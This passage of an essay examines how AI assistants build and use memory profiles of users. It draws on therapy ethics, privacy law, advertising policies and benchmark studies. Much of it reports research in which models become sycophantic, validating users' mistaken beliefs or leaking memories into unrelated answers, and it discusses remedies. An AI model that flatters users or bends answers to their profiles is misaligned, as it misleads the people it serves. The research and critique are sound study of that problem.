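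Enforcing the exclusions also takes some inference, because software can't keep advertisements away from lonely people without judging who seems lonely. That judgement is useful only for the few seconds it takes to withhold the advertisement. If the system saved it to the profile, a measure meant to protect Dana would add a sensitive entry about her.

Meta gives its users less choice. Meta (2025) announced that from December 16, 2025 it would use people's interactions with its AI features to personalise content and advertisements. More than a billion people a month were using Meta AI at the time. Users can adjust their advertising preferences, but they can't opt out of this use of their conversations (Nusca, 2025, *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads*). The research firm EMARKETER reports that Meta excludes chats about religion, politics, health and sexual orientation,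 and that a conversation in one Meta app can affect advertisements in another if the user has linked the accounts.

Anthropic did the opposite, announcing in February 2026 that Claude would not carry ads. This removes advertising as a second role for the assistant, though Anthropic still has subscriptions to sell.

### Confidentiality and chat records

The draft APA code distinguishes confidentiality from privilege, which people often confuse. Confidentiality is the therapist's duty not to disclose information they have agreed to protect to unauthorised people. Privilege is the client's legal right to stop the therapist from revealing that information in court. The US Supreme Court recognised this privilege in federal courts in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), reasoning that people won't speak frankly if their words may later be used against them.

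Confidentiality and privilege both have limits. Psychologists may disclose information without consent when the law requires it, as with suspected child abuse, or permits it to protect someone from harm. They may also disclose the minimum needed to get paid. A court can override privilege in some cases, such as when clients make their own mental state an issue in a lawsuit. But these exceptions are fairly well known, and psychologists have to explain the limits of confidentiality at the start when feasible.

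A chat with an assistant has no equivalent privilege. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged this in July 2025. He said that people tell ChatGPT the most personal things in their lives and that he thought the law should change. The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, covers most therapists who bill insurers electronically but generally doesn't cover consumer chatbots. Users have to rely mainly on the company's promises, general privacy law and regulators such as the FTC, which can act when a company breaks those promises.

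Those promises also have exceptions. According to Carter's (2026) consumer guide, *Is ChatGPT Safe?*, OpenAI can review flagged conversations and removes deleted chats within 30 days, apart from legal and safety exceptions. The legal exception applied in May 2025, when a judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had chosen to delete. The order lasted until September. These users had no part in the dispute, and most had no way of knowing when they typed that a lawsuit could affect how long OpenAI kept their conversations.

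A designer can't create a legal privilege, but can have the assistant store fewer inferences about its users, which leaves less for a court to order the company to disclose.

### Laws that borrow therapy's limits

Several American states have begun to write parts of the therapist's role into law. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots, HB 452, has the most to do with user profiles. The chatbot must disclose that it is an AI before a user starts, again after a gap of more than seven days, and whenever the user asks. The company may not sell or share users' identifiable health information or what they type, with narrow exceptions. The law also comes close to banning a chatbot from being both a confidant and an advertising channel. The company must clearly label any advertisement in the conversation and disclose the commercial tie. It can't use what a user types to decide whether to show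 an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it, except when promoting the chatbot itself.

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, restricts AI therapy more tightly but includes less about data. It forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists can use AI for administrative work, but they can't let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions or detect emotions. They must review any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada passed a related law in 2025 that bars companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide mental health care.

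California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human, and must maintain and publish a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. New York's law on companion chatbots, in force since November 2025, also requires a suicide protocol and regular reminders that the user isn't talking to a human.

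None of these laws clearly covers Dana's assistant. Utah's applies if the company presents the product as therapy or a reasonable person would believe that it provides therapy. Illinois's applies to therapy services, and California's exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A general-purpose assistant that mostly writes emails but sometimes comforts people could arguably fall under California's definition, but would probably fall outside Utah's. So the strictest rule on advertising covers products marketed as mental health tools, but may not cover the far larger general-purpose assistants that people also confide in.

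### The case for combining roles

The best argument for a combined assistant is that what it learns in one role can improve its work in the others. Knowing that Dana is vegetarian and works nights helps it with both her shopping and her recipes. If she used a separate app for each task, she would have to repeat herself, and several companies would hold her details, each with different security and terms. Keeping everything with one company can be better for her privacy if that company behaves well.

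Advertising also pays for access to assistants. OpenAI argues that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT and that advertisements help keep the free and cheap plans fast and capable. For someone who can't afford a subscription, a ban on advertising could mean a worse assistant or none. Therapy compares poorly on access, because its careful separation of roles comes with a fee that many people can't pay.

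I don't think free access justifies every use of the profile, though. An advertisement chosen from the current conversation also brings in money. Using Dana's past chats presumably brings in more, but anyone defending that use has to show that the extra income is worth the extra intrusion, and OpenAI hasn't published the figures that would settle it.

The defence is strongest when the advertiser's money doesn't change the answer and users can refuse one role and keep the others without giving up too much. OpenAI states that advertisements run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers can't alter its responses. Outsiders could test this by comparing answers on accounts with and without advertisements. Free users of ChatGPT can switch advertisements off, but they then get fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation. This is a real drawback, though a smaller one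 than losing the assistant.

The last condition is that what a user confides to the assistant in one role is used only in that role. Published policies are weakest on this condition. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its advertising test had "no impact on consumer trust metrics". This is only mildly reassuring, because people can keep trusting a system without ever having seen where their data goes. Users are also less comfortable with advertisers holding inferences about them than with the platform doing so.

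### Listing the roles and blocking the flows

A designer can start by listing every role the assistant plays, including the ones that users don't think of as roles, such as advertising channel or source of training data. The next step is to list which facts can pass from each role to each other role. For Dana, part of the list might look like this:

| Profile entry | Possible new use | Would Dana expect it? | Decision |
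|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian | Ordering groceries | Yes | Allow |
| Vegetarian | Choosing advertisements | Perhaps | Ask first |
| Nurse on night shifts | Choosing a delivery slot | Yes | Allow |
| Three messages at 3 a.m. about exhaustion | Advertising supplements | No | Block |
| May be depressed | Any advertisement or purchase | No | Block |
| Avoids conflict with her partner | Suggestions in a shared household account | No | Block |

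The third column needs evidence. A clause in the terms of service doesn't show that anyone expects a flow, so the designer should describe it to ordinary users in a sentence and ask whether it surprises them. If users disagree, the assistant can ask each one when the new use first comes up. Someone should write down the reason for each flow the company allows, as the therapist did after the snowstorm, so a reviewer can check it later.

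Blocking a flow means that the second system can't read the entry. If the model were only told not to mention Dana's exhaustion, the advertising system could still use it. The block also has to cover copies. ChatGPT, for example, keeps a history of advertisements and a list of advertising topics that users delete separately from their chats, so a designer should check whether deleting a memory also removes any topic derived from it.

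Users will usually notice a failure as an unsettling coincidence, such as an advertisement for sleep supplements the day after a bad night. One such advertisement proves little, since many people see them. A better test uses many pairs of identical accounts. In each pair, one account mentions exhaustion in a private conversation, and then both ask the same questions about soup. If the accounts that mentioned exhaustion see noticeably more advertisements for sleep products, private conversations are affecting the advertisements, even if the policy forbids it.

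## Choosing what to record and keeping it correctable

Blocking a flow protects Dana only from uses that somebody thought of in advance. If the assistant never saves an entry, no other system can read it and the assistant can't use it in later answers. Therapists make a similar choice when they write notes, and US privacy law gives extra protection to session notes that they keep separate from the medical record. A designer has to decide which subjects to leave out, how long to keep entries about the rest, and how much evidence an inference needs before the assistant saves it.

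### What Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini leave out

Companies mostly choose what to record by subject. Under the policy Anthropic introduced in August 2026 with *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude's memory leaves out health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity and similar topics unless the user opts in. Anthropic gives the example of someone with a gluten allergy, who might opt in to avoid explaining it every time they ask for recipes. After a user opts in, Claude shows a notice whenever it saves something sensitive. If the user declines the notice or later turns the setting off, Anthropic removes the sensitive items already in memory. Mobile apps too old to display the notice don't save such items. Claude doesn't save a few kinds of information even if the user asks, including government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal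 history and immigration status.

The notices have a drawback. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* reports that the ZDNET writer David Gewirtz doubts that someone who is struggling will find it reassuring to see a warning each time they discuss the problem. He may well be right. But the moment of saving is when the user best remembers what they meant, so it's the easiest time to catch a mistake.

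OpenAI's position is less clear. Its help page for a year-end feature, *Your Year with ChatGPT*, says OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks. Its main memory page warns only that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it. Both can be true, since training a model to avoid something doesn't guarantee that it will. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Kiran Garimella examined roughly 12,000 real ChatGPT memories and found 84 highly sensitive ones, belonging to 46 users, on subjects such as addiction, domestic violence, immigration status and active mental health crises. That is under 1% of the memories, and users may have asked ChatGPT to save some of them, but they could also do the most damage if the wrong person saw them.

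Google is more permissive about storage. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Gemini may use sensitive information from a user's chats to personalise its answers once Memory is on. Google's restraint applies to how Gemini uses that information. According to *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026), Google aims to keep Gemini from making unprompted assumptions about things like health, though Gemini will discuss them if the user asks. Gemini's personalisation is also easier to undo in one way, because deleting a chat is enough to stop Gemini from personalising with it, which isn't always true of ChatGPT or Claude.

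Filtering by subject is a sensible default and easy to explain, but it works less well on a profile like Dana's, where whether she said something matters at least as much as what it is about. The gluten allergy she mentioned and the depression the assistant guessed at are both "health", but she could confirm the allergy and has never heard of the guess. The guess that she "avoids conflict with her partner" isn't clearly on Anthropic's list of sensitive topics, and Claude's memory is meant to cover the people in a user's life. The filter could therefore drop the allergy, which she'd like the assistant to remember, and keep the guess about her relationship, which she'd object to.

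Leaving something out of memory doesn't erase it either. The chat remains, and on paid plans Claude can search old chats. In ChatGPT, "Don't mention this again" reduces later references to a subject but deletes nothing. To remove a fact completely, a ChatGPT user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where they first shared it, and any copy in a file or connected app.

### Four kinds of memory

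Jewell and colleagues' August 2026 framework for AI mental health tools sorts memory into four types by purpose rather than subject.

Episodic memory holds dated events, such as an argument or a week of bad sleep. Semantic memory holds stable background, such as a job or a sick parent, which the system should check with the user from time to time because it can change. Pattern memory holds regularities that only become visible over many sessions, such as withdrawing from friends whenever mood drops. State-responsive memory holds the user's current state. It expires when the session ends, and anyone who wants to keep part of it longer has to give a reason.

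The expiry rule prevents the common error of treating a passing mood as a lasting trait. Suppose that after a terrible shift, Dana types that she is useless at her job. That's worth knowing during the conversation, but if the system saves it as a fact about her, it may still make gentle remarks about her self-esteem months later.

Patterns face the strictest test. A new pattern starts as a candidate and becomes established only after it has recurred in several sessions and more than one source of evidence supports it. What users report about themselves in a structured questionnaire, or confirm when the system asks, counts for more than what the AI infers from conversation. When a later session contradicts an established pattern, the system should weaken the pattern or begin to retire it, rather than explain the session away. Jewell and colleagues don't specify how many sessions or how much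 contradiction these changes require, and leave those thresholds for later research.

They also list how each type fails. Episodic memory can bring up an event that is irrelevant or painful. Semantic memory goes out of date. Pattern memory can find a pattern that isn't there. Pointing out a real pattern can also do harm, because a person who keeps hearing that they withdraw under stress may come to see it as who they are.

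All six authors have financial ties to Yuna Health, and the framework has not been tested. It also relies on clinicians to oversee the system, and no clinician oversees Dana's assistant. It would therefore be a mistake for a general-purpose product to copy the whole framework, including features such as tracking a shopper's "avoidance cycles". But the rules on expiry and contradiction don't depend on clinicians, and they would improve almost any user profile.

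OpenAI already applies something like the expiry rule in one narrow area. Since May 2026, ChatGPT has been able to use "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of serious risk. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes these notes as kept for a limited time and separate from ordinary memory. A model trained for the task writes them, and in more than 4,000 evaluations they averaged lower for factual accuracy (4.34 out of 5) than for relevance to safety (4.93).

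### Why a detailed picture can still be wrong

Therapists know their clients far better than any assistant knows Dana, and they still miss things that matter. *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (Hannan et al., 2005) compared clinicians' predictions with those of a statistical method. *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System* (Lambert, 2015) gives the fullest account of the study. Over three weeks, forty therapists, half of them trainees, predicted after every session whether the client would finish therapy worse off than at the start. Their predictions covered 550 clients. They knew that about 8% of clients deteriorate and that a wrong guess would have no consequences for the client.

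At a rate of 8%, about 44 of those clients would be expected to get worse, and 40 did. The therapists predicted that three would, and were right about one. That prediction came from a trainee. The experienced therapists, who averaged ten years of practice after their doctorates, identified none of the clients who got worse.

The statistical method used a 45-item questionnaire that clients fill in before each session, which takes about five minutes. By Lambert's account, it caught 36 of the 40 clients who got worse. The original paper's summary reports that it caught 85% of them by the third session and 100% by the end of treatment. Lambert is a partner in the company that sells the questionnaire, and a useful method must also avoid false alarms, since flagging all 550 clients would have caught all 40. Even so, the therapists were trying to identify these clients, and catching only one of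 the 40 is a very poor result.

Optimism explains part of it. Lambert cites a survey in which 90% of therapists placed themselves in the top quarter of their profession and none thought they were below average. The rarity of deterioration probably explains some of the rest. A therapist who assumes that nobody will deteriorate is right about 510 of the 550 clients, or 93%. With thirty clients a year, they would be wrong only two or three times, so they would get little warning.

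Therapists' notes also often fail to record that a client has got worse. In *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?*, Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2010) went through five years of records at a university counselling centre and found 70 sessions where the client's questionnaire score was clearly worse than at intake. The therapist's note mentioned any worsening in 15 of them and recorded an improvement in two. They then looked at 41 cases that should have been obvious, where the score had worsened by at least 30 points since the previous session, more than double the change that counts as reliable. Thirteen of those notes mentioned it. Therapists don't write down everything they notice, so the true detection rate could be higher, but a note that omits the decline still misleads whoever reads it next.

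*Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* suggests that software would not do better than clinicians. Clinicians in the trial correctly predicted whether patients would be free of self-injury after treatment 63% of the time. A machine-learning model was right 67% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study also found no sign that clinicians were more accurate when they felt more confident, or that they improved as they saw more patients.

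The algorithm in Hannan and colleagues' study had a fresh answer from the client before every session and a stated expectation to compare it with. The therapists had neither, and neither does an assistant that infers Dana's mood from her messages. The assistant also has less training than the therapists and less information to work from.

Researchers have also tested showing therapists the scores from asking clients how they are doing, a practice called routine outcome monitoring. Lambert reports that it improves results for clients whose therapy is on course to fail. A 2021 meta-analysis of 58 studies by Kim de Jong and colleagues found a small average benefit of about 0.15 standard deviations. This means that about 56 in 100 clients whose therapists got feedback did better than the average client whose therapist didn't.

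Designers can learn more from what happens after a bad score. Clients who are off track fill in a second questionnaire with items such as "My therapist seems glad to see me". A low rating on that item gives the therapist something to change at the next session, unlike a general impression that the relationship has cooled. An assistant should not make Dana answer 45 questions before it finds her a recipe, but it can ask whether last week's meal plan worked, and it should believe her answer over its own guess.

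### What people don't correct

A therapist's picture of a client also goes wrong because clients leave things out. In a survey published in 2016, the psychologists Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber asked 547 therapy clients about dishonesty, and 93% said they had lied to their therapist at least once. The most common lie, which 54% admitted, was to play down how bad they felt. Nearly a third had hidden or misrepresented suicidal thoughts, and more than a quarter had pretended to like something the therapist said or suggested. The respondents were volunteers answering online, so the percentages may not hold for all clients, but the problem is unlikely to be rare.

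Therapists often don't notice when they have misjudged a patient. *We Just Did Not Get on*, a study of young adults whom psychodynamic therapy hadn't helped, found that their therapists had overestimated what these patients could manage and underestimated their difficulties. When a client nods at an interpretation, the therapist may be right, or the client may just be being polite.

People may be franker with a machine. In an experiment that Gale Lucas and colleagues published in 2014, people who believed a computer was interviewing them were less afraid of disclosing things than people who believed a human was in control. Such frankness helps with what users volunteer, but it does little to get wrong entries corrected, because users can't correct an entry they haven't seen, and ChatGPT's memory summary doesn't show everything. If Dana never objects to the entry "avoids conflict with her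 partner", the most likely reason is that she has never read it.

An assistant should therefore never count silence as confirmation, and a hesitant yes is only weak evidence. If the assistant remarks that Dana seems to put her partner's feelings first and she types "I guess so", the system may record this as a fact she stated. People can come to accept, and sometimes to remember, things that someone else suggested, so the record should show who suggested the idea.

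### How much a warning sign is worth

When a condition is uncommon, even an honest user and a good detector can produce an unreliable entry. How unreliable it is depends on the condition's prevalence (the share of people who have it), the detector's sensitivity (the share of people with the condition whom it flags), and the detector's specificity (the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag).

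Suppose 8% of an assistant's users are depressed, and a detector reading their messages has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. These figures are only illustrative, and they would be respectable for a detector that has never asked anyone a question. Among 1,000 users, 80 are depressed and the detector flags 64 of them. The other 920 are not depressed, but it flags 10% of those too, which is 92 people. So it flags 156 users, and 64 of them are depressed:

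P(depressed | flag) = (0.80 × 0.08) / (0.80 × 0.08 + 0.10 × 0.92) = 0.064 / 0.156 ≈ 41%

A flag from a depression detector that sounds 80% or 90% accurate is wrong more often than it is right, but it still raises the chance that a user is depressed from 8% to 41%. That could justify asking the user about it, but not recording depression as a settled fact in the user's profile.

Suppose a second detector with the same accuracy uses different evidence, such as how Dana answers when the assistant asks how she has been sleeping on her days off. Among the users the first detector flagged, it flags about 51 of the 64 who are depressed and 9 of the 92 who are not. Of the 60 people both detectors flag, 51 are depressed, or 85%.

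The jump from 41% to 85% depends on the two signals being independent both among people who are depressed and among people who are not. Within each group, the first detector going off must not make the second more likely to go off. If the second signal only repeats the first, it flags the same 156 people and the figure stays at 41%, however many times the system runs the check.

In Woodward's example of this mistake, hundreds of photos of a man at a golf course might lead Gemini to conclude that he loves golf, when he actually loves his son, who plays. The later photos add almost no evidence, because they all have the same cause. Dana's three messages at 3 a.m. have the same weakness, since one run of night shifts could explain all three.

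Her job also changes the detector's accuracy. Healthy night nurses are much more likely to write about exhaustion at 3 a.m. than healthy people who work days. If the detector wrongly flags half of the night workers who aren't depressed, and the other figures stay the same, it flags 460 healthy people along with the 64 depressed ones, and a flag based on the same messages is right only 12% of the time. A detector that shows 90% specificity when tested on all users could still fail badly for nurses, bakers and parents of newborns.

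In the same example, a user's leaving an entry uncorrected is only weak evidence that it is right. Suppose 95% of users leave a correct entry alone and 90% leave a wrong one alone, because most people never open the settings page. Of the 156 flagged users, about 61 who are depressed and 83 who are not would leave the entry alone. The chance that a user who does so is depressed is then 42%, up from 41% for all flagged users.

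This supports Jewell and colleagues' demand for more than one source, but real signals are rarely fully independent. Two detectors that read the same conversation will be misled by the same misunderstandings in it, and an answer Dana gives on a bad day will be gloomy about everything. So 85% is the most we can expect from two signals of this quality, and most pairs will fall below it. Systems that build summaries in the background carry an extra risk. If an old guess influences an answer, and the system later reads that answer as part of the chat history, it can count its own guess as new evidence.

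### A record that can be proved wrong

Each saved entry should carry enough information for Dana, or for the system itself, to find out that it is wrong. Six fields are enough: the claim, the evidence for it, the confidence, the date, an expiry, and what would refute it. Two of Dana's entries might look like this:

| Field | Stated fact | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Works nights as a nurse | May avoid conflict with her partner |
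| Evidence | Her own message about a freezable lasagne | Two requests to soften a text to him |
| Confidence | High, because she said it | Low, because both requests are the same kind of evidence |
| Date | 3 November | 20 November |
| Expiry | Check with her after six months | Delete after 30 days without new, independent evidence |
| What would refute it | A new job or a change of rota | She raises a disagreement with him directly, or softens her texts to everyone |

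The field for what would refute the claim takes the most thought. The system should fill it in when it saves the entry, before it sees any contrary evidence. Otherwise, if Dana has a heated argument with her partner, the assistant can decide that she had been avoiding conflict until then, and keep an entry that the argument should have refuted. Clinicians are also tempted to explain away contrary evidence, and explanations were the less reliable part of the Norwegian formulations too. If neither the designer nor the model can name an observation that would count against a claim, the assistant shouldn't save it.

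A system's confidence scores should be checked against users' judgments. When it marks guesses "78%", users who review them should confirm about 78 in 100. If they confirm only 50, the number misleads people more than a plain "low" would. An expiry date on each entry is cruder but needs no calibration, and it limits the harm from false entries even for the many users who will never review anything.

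The evidence field also lets the system delete an inference when someone deletes the messages behind it, and it can help keep deleted inferences from coming back. When Dana deletes "may avoid conflict with her partner", the two requests behind that guess are still in her chat history, and the next background pass could produce it again. OpenAI similarly warns that someone who turns memory off and later on again may find that ChatGPT has created new memories from chats that were still there. To keep the guess about Dana from returning, it's better to mark the two requests so that the system no longer draws conclusions from them. A list of claims she has rejected would also work, but it would itself be a collection of sensitive claims about her.

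A fact that the user stated, such as "vegetarian", needs only a source, a date and perhaps an occasional check. The full six-field form is for inferences, and it is useful partly because it makes them more work to keep. The depression entry wouldn't go in the profile, because on the figures above it is between 12% and 41% likely to be true, it rests on one kind of evidence, and Dana has neither raised the subject nor answered a question about it. If she tells the assistant that she has depression and would like it to remember, the entry becomes a stated fact and the assistant can record it.

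A designer can test this with invented users. One sends the same complaint on ten nights, and the system's confidence should barely rise after the first. A second mentions a new day job, and the system should weaken or drop everything that depended on night shifts. A third contradicts an established pattern twice, to test whether the system retires it. Jewell and colleagues suggest measuring how often a system retires a pattern after contradictory evidence. A system that never does is accumulating labels it doesn't correct. In ordinary use, the same failure might be an assistant that still treats a break-up delicately months after the couple got back together.

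## Using the profile without bending the answer to it

A profile entry can be accurate and up to date and still make an answer worse. The model processes the entry along with the question, so the entry can change an answer that never mentions it. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a test of emotional understanding. Kevin unexpectedly learns that he is getting a promotion, and the model has to pick what he most likely feels. The correct answer is joy, but with a profile of the user in its context, a model may pick pride or relief. Kevin isn't the user, so the user's circumstances shouldn't matter. A user who saw only the answer "relief" would have no reason to suspect that their own profile had produced it.

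### Collusion

In a related failure, which therapists call collusion, the therapist adopts the client's view or stops questioning it because disagreement would strain the relationship. Suppose a client has described every boss he has had as a bully. After a year of these stories, a therapist who likes him may respond to the next one with sympathy and never ask what happened. The client feels understood, but neither of them finds out whether this boss was a bully.

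Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, discuss the most dangerous case, in which the client's view is a delusion. They describe good treatment as a balance of support and gentle confrontation, and argue that chatbots upset this balance because they are trained to satisfy users. People with psychosis have long worked books, films and radio into their delusions, but a chatbot can reply and agree. The article is a commentary with no new data, and most collusion is much milder than this.

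Therapists have supervisors partly because it is hard for a therapist to notice their own collusion with a client. A supervisor doesn't need the client's goodwill and can ask why the therapist has stopped asking questions. A supervisor who relies on the therapist's account may still hear only the client's view at second hand, so recordings of sessions help. An assistant is in a worse position than the therapist because it has no supervisor and its context usually contains only the user's side of each story.

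### How much profiles change answers

PersistBench, a benchmark by Pulipaka and colleagues, has 500 samples, each pairing a set of memories with a question. In 200, a memory from one part of the user's life could leak into an answer about another. Another 200 test for memory-induced sycophancy, where a stored belief or trait leads the model to agree with the user when it should answer objectively. The last 100 test whether the model still uses memories when it needs them. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 97% for sycophancy.

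These rates don't estimate how often assistants fail in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately searched for failures. Their software generated memories and questions, tried them on three models, and kept developing the combinations that led to bad answers. The researchers then tested the most effective combinations on three further models, and human reviewers checked every sample for realism. The scoring is also strict, because each model answers three times and one bad answer counts as a failure. A model that gave a bad answer 22% of the time, independently on each try, would fail 1 − 0.78³ ≈ 53% of the samples.

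PersistBench is more useful for comparisons. GPT-5.2 failed 4% of the leakage samples and a reasoning version of Qwen3 failed 91%, so leakage is not inevitable. Randomly swapping memories between samples cut leakage failures by a factor of 2 to 12, so the specific memories caused most of them. Skill at using memory gave little protection against sycophancy. Gemini 3 Pro failed only 4% of the samples that required a memory, but it failed every sycophancy sample.

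For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each, and condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile. They then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, with and without the profiles. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the forum had decided in all ten cases that the poster had. Each question ended with some version of "Was I wrong?", and an answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

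| Model | Sycophantic answers without a profile | Change with a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change |

The students' full conversations contained more about them than the profiles did, but raised sycophancy by only 12, 2 and 4 points in the first three models. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, mattered more than the profile's contents. Some models also became more agreeable after long conversations that had nothing to do with the user (by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout). The study used only ten scenarios, and its profiles came from a simple prompt, so a commercial memory system might do better or worse.

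Part of the problem starts earlier, when the system selects what to save. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief, and ran them through three commercial memory systems. They then asked models questions on which the belief would lead to a wrong answer. On moral questions that GPT-5.2 had answered correctly with no context, it switched to the user's wrong answer 5.7% of the time when given the whole conversation, and 41.2% of the time when given only the memories saved by Mem0, one of the three systems.

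The memories kept what the user had said but often lost the assistant's reply. With Mem0, the rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the mistaken belief (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%), and fell to 6.9% only if the user had admitted the mistake. So if Dana calls a colleague lazy and the assistant suggests another explanation, her profile may record only that the colleague is lazy.

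Profiles can also affect some users more than others. Fang and colleagues tested 15 models on questions like the one about Kevin, using thirty invented users, each in a privileged and a disadvantaged version. Adding a profile changed accuracy significantly in 11 of the 15 models, almost always for the worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 90.9% to 80.1% with privileged profiles and to 77.4% with disadvantaged ones. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 84.9% to 81.6% and 76.6%, respectively. In a second test, which asked for advice on handling an emotion, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse for women and non-binary users than for men. They had already removed questions whose answers might reasonably depend on a person's background.

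The most careful recent figure is smaller. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counted agreement as a failure only if the user's claim called for correction or qualification. Across 14 models, putting the user's profile directly before the question raised such failures by 7 percentage points on average. These studies all tested models older than those OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now sell. The results for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 suggest that developers can reduce the problem, although GPT-5.2 still failed 59% of PersistBench's sycophancy samples.

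### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is an instruction. Pulipaka and colleagues told models to ignore memories unless they were strictly necessary, which suppressed helpful personalisation along with the failures. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, measured a similar trade-off in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A reminder to use memory only when appropriate raised scores by up to 32 points when a memory conflicted with evidence, but lowered them by 13 to 21 points on tasks that called for personalisation. Asking the model "Are you sure?" lowered average performance by 10 to 28 points, so having a model reconsider its answer using the same profile is a poor substitute for a supervisor.

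The system can instead filter memories, passing on only those whose wording is close enough to the question. With a strict threshold, Pulipaka and colleagues cut leakage from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but failures on the samples that needed a memory rose from 20% to 97%, which is little better than switching memory off. When a second model chose the memories, leakage fell to 31%, performance on the samples that needed a memory worsened slightly, and sycophancy hardly changed.

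*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) kept every memory but grouped them under headings such as health, employment and finance. The best version let the software add its own headings. Across seven models, it reduced leakage on PersistBench by 8.8 points from an average of 56.2%, and the models became slightly better at using relevant memories. This is a good result for a change of layout, but sycophancy stayed at about 95%, probably because the belief that causes it is often about the same subject as the question, so a heading doesn't mark it as out of place.

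*Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that keeps, rewrites or drops each memory depending on its type and what the question requires. For instance, the gate can rewrite a user's opinion so that it reaches the model marked as a belief and not an established fact. The gate lowered sycophancy on factual questions in all four small models tested. It also kept much more of the benefit of memory than dropping every memory did. For Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy was 44% with the gate and 14% with no memories.

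Saving better memories looks even more promising. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's extracted memories with a short summary covering both sides of the conversation, sycophancy on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%. Accuracy on a separate recall test rose slightly, from 73.6% to 75.7%. Their method had no way to update the summaries, so over months they would pile up and contradict each other. A designer can keep both sides of the conversation and avoid this problem by saving the assistant's correction next to the claim it corrected.

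Developers can also train the model itself. Fang and colleagues trained two small models on 500 examples, rewarding correct answers that the user's profile had not influenced. Training turned privileged users' 5.5-point advantage with one model, Gemma-2-2B, into a 2.3-point disadvantage, and lowered that model's score for following instructions from 59.5% to 55.4%.

### Could training on preferences bring sycophancy back?

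None of these remedies involves asking users what they want. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had once put to ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on their own memories and the other didn't. With ordinary instructions to the model, participants preferred the answer with memory 38.7% of the time and the one without it 41.9% of the time, and otherwise had no preference. With instructions to personalise as much as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers had picked pairs whose answers differed a lot, so these percentages don't describe ordinary questions.

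Among pairs of answers where people had a clear preference, people chose the answer with memory 45% of the time, while an AI judge chose it 67% of the time. A developer who relied on such judges would push an assistant towards more personalisation than its users want.

The researchers therefore built a reward model, a program that predicts which answer people will prefer and that developers can use in training. It predicted 72.8% of clear preferences correctly, compared with 55% for always guessing that people preferred the answer written without memory. That is close to the limit, since people who faced their own clear choices again three days later chose the same answer 73.9% of the time. But the two features that counted most towards a preference were extra headings and greater length. Nobody has yet shown that training on this model improves an assistant.

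A reward model like this could help train an assistant to recognize when a memory is intrusive, but it can't reliably train it to recognize when a memory has made the answer wrong, because participants chose the answer they would rather receive. If people prefer to hear that they are in the right, the training will reward an assistant for telling them so.

Whether people prefer validating answers depends on who is choosing and what they asked. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human preferences and found only a weak overall preference for validation, often strongest where the user deserved it. This counts against the common explanation that human feedback simply teaches models to flatter. But when users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, voters on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, favored the more validating answer by 23 points.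 In a collection designed to capture diverse values, people slightly favored the less validating answer.

So preference training could bring sycophancy back, particularly in personal disputes, where an agreeable assistant may also make users rely on it more. A sensible precaution is to use people's preferences only to learn whether a memory belonged in an answer, and to score accuracy separately on questions where the user is known to be wrong.

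### Dana asks about a colleague

Suppose Dana writes that a colleague asked their manager for Saturday off and the manager gave Dana the shift without asking her. She now works Friday, Saturday and Sunday. Did her colleague treat her unfairly?

With no profile, a good assistant might reply that it depends on what the colleague knew. Asking for a day off is normal, but offering Dana's weekend without telling her would be inconsiderate. The manager should have checked with Dana in either case. Dana could start by asking her colleague what she had requested.

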